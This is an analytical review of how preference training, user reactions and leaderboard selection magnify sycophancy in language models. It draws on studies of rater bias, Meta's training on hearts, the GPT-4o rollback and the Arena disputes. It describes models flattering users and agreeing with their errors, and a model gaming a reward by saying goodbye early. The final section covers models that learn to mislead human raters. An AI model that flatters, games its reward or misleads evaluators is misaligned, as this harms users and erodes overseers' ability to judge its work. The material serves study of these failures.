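Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from an existing model, and did not use human ratings or train any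 policies.

### Which traits grow

These curves describe overall quality and do not identify the behaviours that change. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for any single trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if it does not, so that the average of g is the trait's share of all answers. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(βr) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base policy. Writing E₀ for an average under the base policy, the trait's share after training is

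E[g] = E₀[g · exp(βr)] / Z

Subtracting its original share, E₀[g], gives

E[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g · exp(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The expression in brackets is a covariance, and Z is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with exp(βr) among the base policy's answers.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the same result is easier to use as odds:

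new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among base answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among those without it. Suppose 40% of the base policy's answers agree with a user's error, and these answers all score 0.3 higher than the ones that correct it. Training multiplies the original odds of agreement, 0.4/0.6, by exp(0.3β). Agreement rises to about 47% at β = 1, 75% at β = 5 and 93% at β = 10. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 means that raters choose the agreeing answer only 57% of the time.

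When two answers start out equally likely, training raises the raters' odds to the power β. In the earlier example, this turned the 60:40 split between answers A and B into about 98:2 at β = 10.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies what happens when nothing restrains the optimisation. If two answers have almost equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can then switch the policy from always giving one to always giving the other. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, but reduces the reward the policy gets. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect, which weakens as β grows. If two answers start out equally likely, moving the first one's reward from 0.1 below the second's to 0.1 above it raises the first one's share from 48% to 52% at β = 1, from 27% to 73% at β = 10, and from almost zero to almost 100% at β = 100.

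At low pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the covariance result reduces to a comparison of averages. If p is the trait's original share,

change in share ≈ β · p · (1 − p) · (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

In the example above, this predicts a rise of 7.2 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 7.4. Shapira and colleagues use this mean-gap condition in most of their later analysis because it is easy to measure.

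The condition can fail at higher β, where a few very high scores dominate the average of exp(βr). Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15. If 40% of answers agree before training, that share falls to 32% at β = 1 but rises to 66% at β = 2. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

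The factor p · (1 − p) makes the effect small when the base policy almost never agrees with the error. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident base policy effectively eliminates the effect, which is true at low β, but a large β can raise agreement substantially even from a low start. With a reward gap of 0.3, agreement that starts at 1% rises to only 1.3% at β = 1 but to 17% at β = 10.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U is the share of base answers that score no higher than a given answer, the trait's share changes by N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)). Only the order of the scores matters, so a small gap has the same effect as a large one if the order is the same. If agreeing answers always score higher than corrections, even slightly, the chosen answer is a correction only when all N draws are corrections. If 40% of the base policy's answers agree, the chosen answer agrees 92% of the time at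 N = 5 and 99% at N = 10. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect is usually weaker.

### From ratings to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correction. Choices between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, provide no information about whether raters prefer agreement. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair.

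Even if raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections in most comparisons, the reward model may not score agreeing answers higher on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 0.5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−5.29) ≈ −0.16, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

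The bias is towards agreeing with whoever is asking, so balancing a dataset politically would not remove it. Raters could favour answers that support the mistakes of both left-wing and right-wing users, and the reward model would then learn to score agreement highly in both cases. Raters might favour these answers because they seem kinder, or because the raters share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as voters on public comparison sites do, but they have not tested this.

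Researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as a tentative belief that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and correct the user in the other 64. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers supporting the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

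Corrections scored higher on most prompts. Style may partly explain the exceptions, because the instructions to support the user could have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, are also small compared with those that companies use.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the measured gap predicts what optimisation does. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so some match was likely. But the result does show that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to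 answers that a model gives without special instructions. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

### Do human ratings cause sycophancy?

The mathematics shows how optimisation would magnify a preference for agreement, but not how strong that preference is among real raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that it exists. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF, using 23 features that included truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

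With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also ran best-of-N with the same reward model after adding text in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. This selected more truthful answers, so without that text, the reward model must sometimes have scored less truthful answers higher.

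In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta questioned the usual reading of such results, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They graded 41,783 instances from three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In all three, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable one. The gap between those two shares of comparisons was only 1.5 percentage points for Community Alignment, but it reached 8.6 points for the Chatbot Arena votes and 10.6 for HH-RLHF.

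The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was often largest when the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, it was +14.5% in HH-RLHF and +14.2% in Chatbot Arena. Raters also tended, reasonably, to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. One exception was Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

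Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately. The last column below, calculated from their figures, covers only these pairs.

| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did | Inappropriate answer's win rate when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
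| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

The researchers describe these differences, of about 2 points or less, as slight. They are small partly because most pairs don't let raters choose between an answer with inappropriate agreement and one without it. When HH-RLHF raters had that choice, they picked the answer with inappropriate agreement 58% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference and the answers were otherwise equal, optimisation at β = 10 would turn the 58:42 split into about 96:4. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this illustrates the risk and is not a forecast.

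Raters in Community Alignment, by contrast, showed almost no preference for inappropriate agreement, so the bias is not a fixed feature of human judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because Arena voters may choose what they personally enjoy, while Community Alignment's annotators work in a setting designed to study values. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and answers, and the researchers could not separate these possible causes. They also did not train any models on the ratings.

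Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. This could happen if most users in the dataset are right, so that agreement and good answers go together, and the model cannot reliably distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility.

Optimisation can also magnify a small bias in a reward that comes from an AI judge rather than human raters. In another experiment, the Meta researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed written criteria. They selected 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and for each value wrote one set of criteria that emphasised it and one that suppressed it. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their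 counterparts. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Sycophancy before the ratings

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in models that had not yet trained on preferences. They tested three open models, SmolLM 3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, sides with the user's stated opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

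Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Fine-tuning raised the score for protecting the user's self-image by 27 to 35 percentage points. Preference training then raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. In the other five, the score fell or stayed the same.

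These results weaken the claim that preference training is always the main cause of sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence about the role of human ratings. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 learned from pairs of answers by other companies' models, so human raters' taste for agreement may have had little influence on them at that stage. Ratings could also have influenced the models before preference training, because developers now take many example answers from existing assistants, which may themselves have learned to please raters. The GPT-4o update fits the view that approval signals cause sycophancy, but OpenAI had changed several things at once.

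Part of the dispute over where sycophancy originates comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, list earlier studies that variously trace it to the first training run, fine-tuning and preference training. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim about the answer. Such claims already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from an unreliable source.

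In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered. Base models largely kept their answers when the user gave no reason and named no alternative. Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even among answers that the two held equally firmly. Matching on firmness matters because further training usually makes models more confident, and a model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its initial confidence. A simple count of changed answers can therefore hide an increase in the user's influence. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones.

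The covariance formula helps reconcile these findings. Earlier training determines p, the share of answers that agree with the user before optimisation. Ratings influence the reward gap, and β determines how much the gap matters. Most of the sycophancy in one model could therefore come from example answers, while in another, ratings could make occasional sycophancy frequent. Where raters favour corrections, the same process reduces sycophancy, consistent with the falls Yang and colleagues observed.

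### How a small average can hide a large effect

Averages across prompts can conceal much of this process, because optimisation acts on the reward gap for each prompt separately. Suppose agreement scores 0.5 higher than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.2 lower on the other 65%. The average gap is only +0.045. If the base policy agrees with the user's error 40% of the time on every prompt, training at β = 10 has these effects:

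| Prompts | Reward gap | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +0.5 | 40% | 99% |
| 65% | −0.2 | 40% | 8% |
| All | +0.045 | 40% | 40% |

The overall rate of agreement does not change, but on about a third of prompts the model now endorses the user's error almost every time. A benchmark that reports only an overall average would show no effect from training, and an audit of the ratings would find almost no bias.

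Those numbers are invented, but real ratings do vary in this way. Among Chatbot Arena votes on invalid claims, the gap was +23.4% for claims about moral and interpersonal matters but −3.5% when users seemed open to correction. To find the prompts where optimisation will do most harm, a developer has to measure the gap separately for different kinds of claim and user, with enough mixed pairs in each group to estimate it.

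## Training and releasing models on live users' reactions

Checking many kinds of claim and user separately takes more ratings than most developers can afford to buy, but users of a released product can supply them. A thumbs-up costs the company almost nothing. User feedback also reflects how people currently use the product, and it comes from the people who know what they wanted from an answer.

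Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, so they may not share the priorities of everyday users. The team, all at Meta, trained a version of the company's Llama model on heart reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot, then tested it on live traffic.

### Choosing a reaction and predicting it

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues chose these hearts over other signals, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or whether a user continued the conversation or came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

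To check that link, they tested whether people's reactions on their first day predicted who would still be active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

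This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. People who already like the product may be more likely to leave hearts and to return, so a model that gets more hearts may not make anyone more likely to come back. The effect is also tiny at realistic rates, because only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart. If the heart ratio means the share of replies with a heart, a rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate.

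Rare reactions are hard to learn from, because a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore oversampled hearts so that they made up 10% of a million training examples. At the natural rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million messages. Oversampling inflates the predictions, since the odds of a heart in the training data (0.1/0.9) are about 111 times the real odds. But it shouldn't change which replies score highest, which is what matters when training picks the best of several.

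The reward model, called P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, and outputs a probability p that the reply will get a heart. Training adds a penalty of −log p if the reply got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it did not.

Each example contains only one answer, rather than the two in a preference comparison, so the researchers checked whether a reward model trained this way can still rank two answers to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The resulting model's accuracy at ranking pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

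On later conversations it had not seen, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counter the problem.

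### Hearts against helpfulness

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version's training gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model built on paid raters' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety reward model. The versions differed in the weight given to users' heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the system sampled four replies to a prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest score, subject to a KL penalty.

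They then compared the three versions in an A/B test, randomly assigning each live user to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
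| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The aggressive version almost certainly earns more hearts than the baseline, but the evidence for the moderate version is weaker.

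The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These are changes in a reward model's average score, and live users did not judge helpfulness. The percentages also mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. The absolute drops, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. They imply that the baseline's answer would win about 52% of comparisons with the moderate version's and about 56% with the aggressive version's. That loss is modest, but the aggressive version gained only 280 extra hearts per million prompts.

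Training on hearts mainly changed the model's tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The versions trained on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The moderate one answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive one said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again each time the user typed more.

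People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, though the user may have been pleased with everything that came before. P[Love] correctly learned that farewells and hearts go together. During training, however, the policy controls when the farewell comes, so it can score well by saying goodbye without first having a good conversation. By the covariance formula, a trait that correlates with higher scores becomes more common, whatever the reason for the correlation.

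The helpfulness reward did little to prevent this because each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a prompt used for hearts could earn a high reward without being helpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the reply a high score.

The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they probably explain little of the gain. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 20,800 more replies per million than the baseline. If those replies still got hearts at twice the average rate, they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the change in tone, which is much harder to judge than a repeated word. The warmer replies may have helped some users, but the model also asked fewer follow-up questions, which others may have needed.

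### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Before training on hearts, the researchers had checked P[Love] against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They calculated each version's average score on 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Even 0.80 would be a strong correlation. Han and colleagues proposed using the score as a release gate, blocking any model predicted to get fewer hearts.

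Such a gate would have approved the model that said the goodbyes, because that model did get more hearts. Its average P[Love] score was 33% above the baseline's, close to the 28% rise in hearts in the live test. The correlation shows that P[Love] can predict hearts, but it doesn't show whether a model that gets more hearts is better.

None of the ten earlier versions had trained on hearts, either. They differed for other reasons, and among such models a rise in hearts may well accompany better conversations. A model trained on the prediction can find ways to raise hearts that the earlier models never used. An average over thousands of prompts also reveals little about a fault that appears in fewer than 3% of replies. The researchers warn that P[Love] mainly captures positive tone and that a release gate needs separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

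### Who reacts and who stays silent

The heart rate depends on people's habits as well as their opinions:

heart rate = share of replies that please the user × share of pleased users who leave a heart

A model can therefore get more hearts by pleasing more people, or by steering conversations towards the moments and moods in which pleased people react, for instance by saying goodbye early.

The label "no heart" covers an answer that misled someone, an answer that worked so well that they closed the app, and every answer to a person who never uses hearts. Someone who gives up on the product leaves no further reactions. People who are affected by the product but don't use it, such as the partner of a user who asks for relationship advice, have no way to rate its answers.

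Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, which can skew an overall average. Suppose that emotional conversations make up 10% of messages but receive half of all hearts, and practical tasks make up the rest. A new model that gets 40% more hearts in emotional conversations and 10% fewer in practical tasks will get 15% more hearts overall, even though it did worse in the category that makes up 90% of messages. Reporting results separately for each kind of task would reveal the decline. Reweighting the tasks would also help, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who never react.

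Negative reactions may be more useful than positive ones for finding faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". In April 2025, however, the company used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them. The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. The combined model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

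In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second post was more detailed and more cautious. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part" when combined, and that it believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

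A new signal could do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. With 90% of the weight on the main reward, the combined gap is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22. With equal weights, it is +0.10. If the base policy flatters half the time, training at β = 10 reduces flattery to 10% in the first case and raises it to 73% in the second. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers only illustrate the explanation.

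Others at the company emphasised different causes. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They later reported that teams examining the update had found that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

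OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change the signal caused. The case is stronger evidence about the release process, on which OpenAI's account and the reporters' mostly agree.

### How the update passed its tests

The update's offline tests, which use prepared prompts and no live users, generally looked good, and so did its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a version known internally as HH won a contest between several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

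OpenAI wrote, however, that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, that some were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns.

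The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped both to train the model and to judge it, so any fondness for flattery would raise the score both times. Testing more people would have made the company more certain of the same answer. Return visits didn't reveal the problem either, and people may keep coming back to a flattering assistant for a long time. This is a problem for the first post's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

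The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users had complained right away. User feedback had contributed to the failure, but it also helped to reveal it, through written complaints that described what was wrong in a way that a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not.

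The version that OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to the reporters, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These commitments change who can overrule users' reactions but do not remove those reactions from training.

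### User signals since the rollback

GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal article. That article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), gave new details of how GPT-4o had learned from its users through a method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a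 distillation of their choices. People involved in the training credited these signals with much of GPT-4o's success with users. But early versions trained heavily on them did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

In this case, as in Meta's, user feedback made the model better liked, with little sign that it made the model more capable. That is not necessarily a drawback, since people want an assistant to be pleasant, but a company cannot treat higher approval as evidence that answers have become more accurate.

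### Selection without training

A developer can optimise for users' reactions without training on them, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that people like best. This is best-of-N applied to whole models. OpenAI did it on a small scale when it chose HH from a handful of candidates, and public comparison sites let developers do it on a larger scale.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site let companies test unreleased models under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the model they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 models that Meta tested this way between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for models that read images.

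The winner of such a contest may be better than the other variants, or it may have been lucky with its voters. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and chance in the voting adds an independent error with a standard deviation of s. Then, if both follow normal distributions, the top score among 27 variants will on average exceed the variants' mean by

2.0 × √(τ² + s²)

and a share τ² / (τ² + s²) of that lead is real. If τ and s are both 10 points, the winner appears 28 points above the mean and is really about 14 points above it. More votes reduce s, so the lucky part fades. With identical variants τ is zero and the whole lead is luck.

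Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, and only chance could explain the gap. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the second gap doesn't prove a difference in quality either.

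The size of the advantage is in dispute. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing several variants raised the best score, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, the company that ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread of scores in the simulation was an arbitrary choice. It used Arena data to estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

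Both sides have an interest in the answer, since most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. Their numbers differ partly because the two sides measured different things. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck, and that finding the best variant is "part of a benchmark's job". LMArena's 11 points cover luck alone. Since errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of votes, the same calculation gives about 19 points after 1,000 votes.

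LMArena is right that fresh votes will correct the part of a variant's lead that came from luck, but they will not correct the part that came from voters' real preferences. If voters lean towards longer answers, or towards agreement on moral questions, choosing among 27 variants will favour the ones that provide these, even if none of the variants was trained on votes. New voters with the same tastes will then confirm the choice.

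Companies that test more models also receive more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. But the models improved little on other tasks, so the experiment still shows that a model can adapt to one kind of test without getting much better at others.

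### Changes to Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of unreleased variants, and to limit how many variants each company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It planned to mark a score as provisional when a company had tested more than 10 variants at once.

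In September 2025 Arena adopted a broader rule. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score of any model that went through anonymous testing is now "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its public release. If a model's score appears before that release, Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires the company to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Companies may still test several variants, within the limits of Arena's capacity, see the results privately and withdraw any they like. The changes therefore address lucky scores and last-minute substitutions, but companies can still select the variants that best suit voters' tastes.

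Arena has also changed whose votes it counts. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it added those votes to the leaderboards, which still leave out people who skip the vote. The new voters were in the middle of a conversation and asked longer and harder questions. They also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, because it knows where each answer appeared and which company's model wrote it. It can't correct for flattery in the same way, because nobody labels which answers flattered the voter.

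Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, has ranked models on longer tasks partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying a request or expressing disapproval. This behaviour includes people who would never press a feedback button, but it also needs interpretation. One measure, steerability, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to count every reply it can judge.

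## Models that mislead or manipulate their raters

Votes, thumbs-up reactions and paid comparisons depend on what a person noticed about an answer. If the person misses a mistake, training can reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. True quality, q, is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Human judgement, h, is a rater's verdict, usually reached in a few minutes. Training reward, r, is the score that training optimises, usually a reward model's prediction of h.

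If all three use the same scale, the amount by which training overrates an answer has two parts:

r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

A bad answer can earn a high reward because the reward model misjudges what people would prefer, or because people misjudge the answer. In 2017, researchers rewarded a summarising model for how much its text overlapped with reference summaries, and it learned to write high-scoring text that was barely readable. A reader would not have been fooled by that text, but an answer with a convincing invented quotation may both score well and fool a reader.

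A developer can find the first kind of error by asking people to rate the latest answers. This check misses the second kind because the raters approve again. Reward and approval then both rise, so the developer's usual measurements show progress even though true quality hasn't improved.

Fooling people is also harder than fooling a reward model. Training optimises only for the reward, so a trick that raises the reward fools people only if they share the reward model's weakness. They often will, because the reward model learned from their ratings.

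### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, models answered questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. In the second, they wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

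The researchers used PPO with three rewards. For question answering, one reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind. For programming, there were too few ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

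Real people then judged the results. For question answering, 35 raters from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions that the model wrote before and after training. They didn't know which version had written each answer, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

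| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
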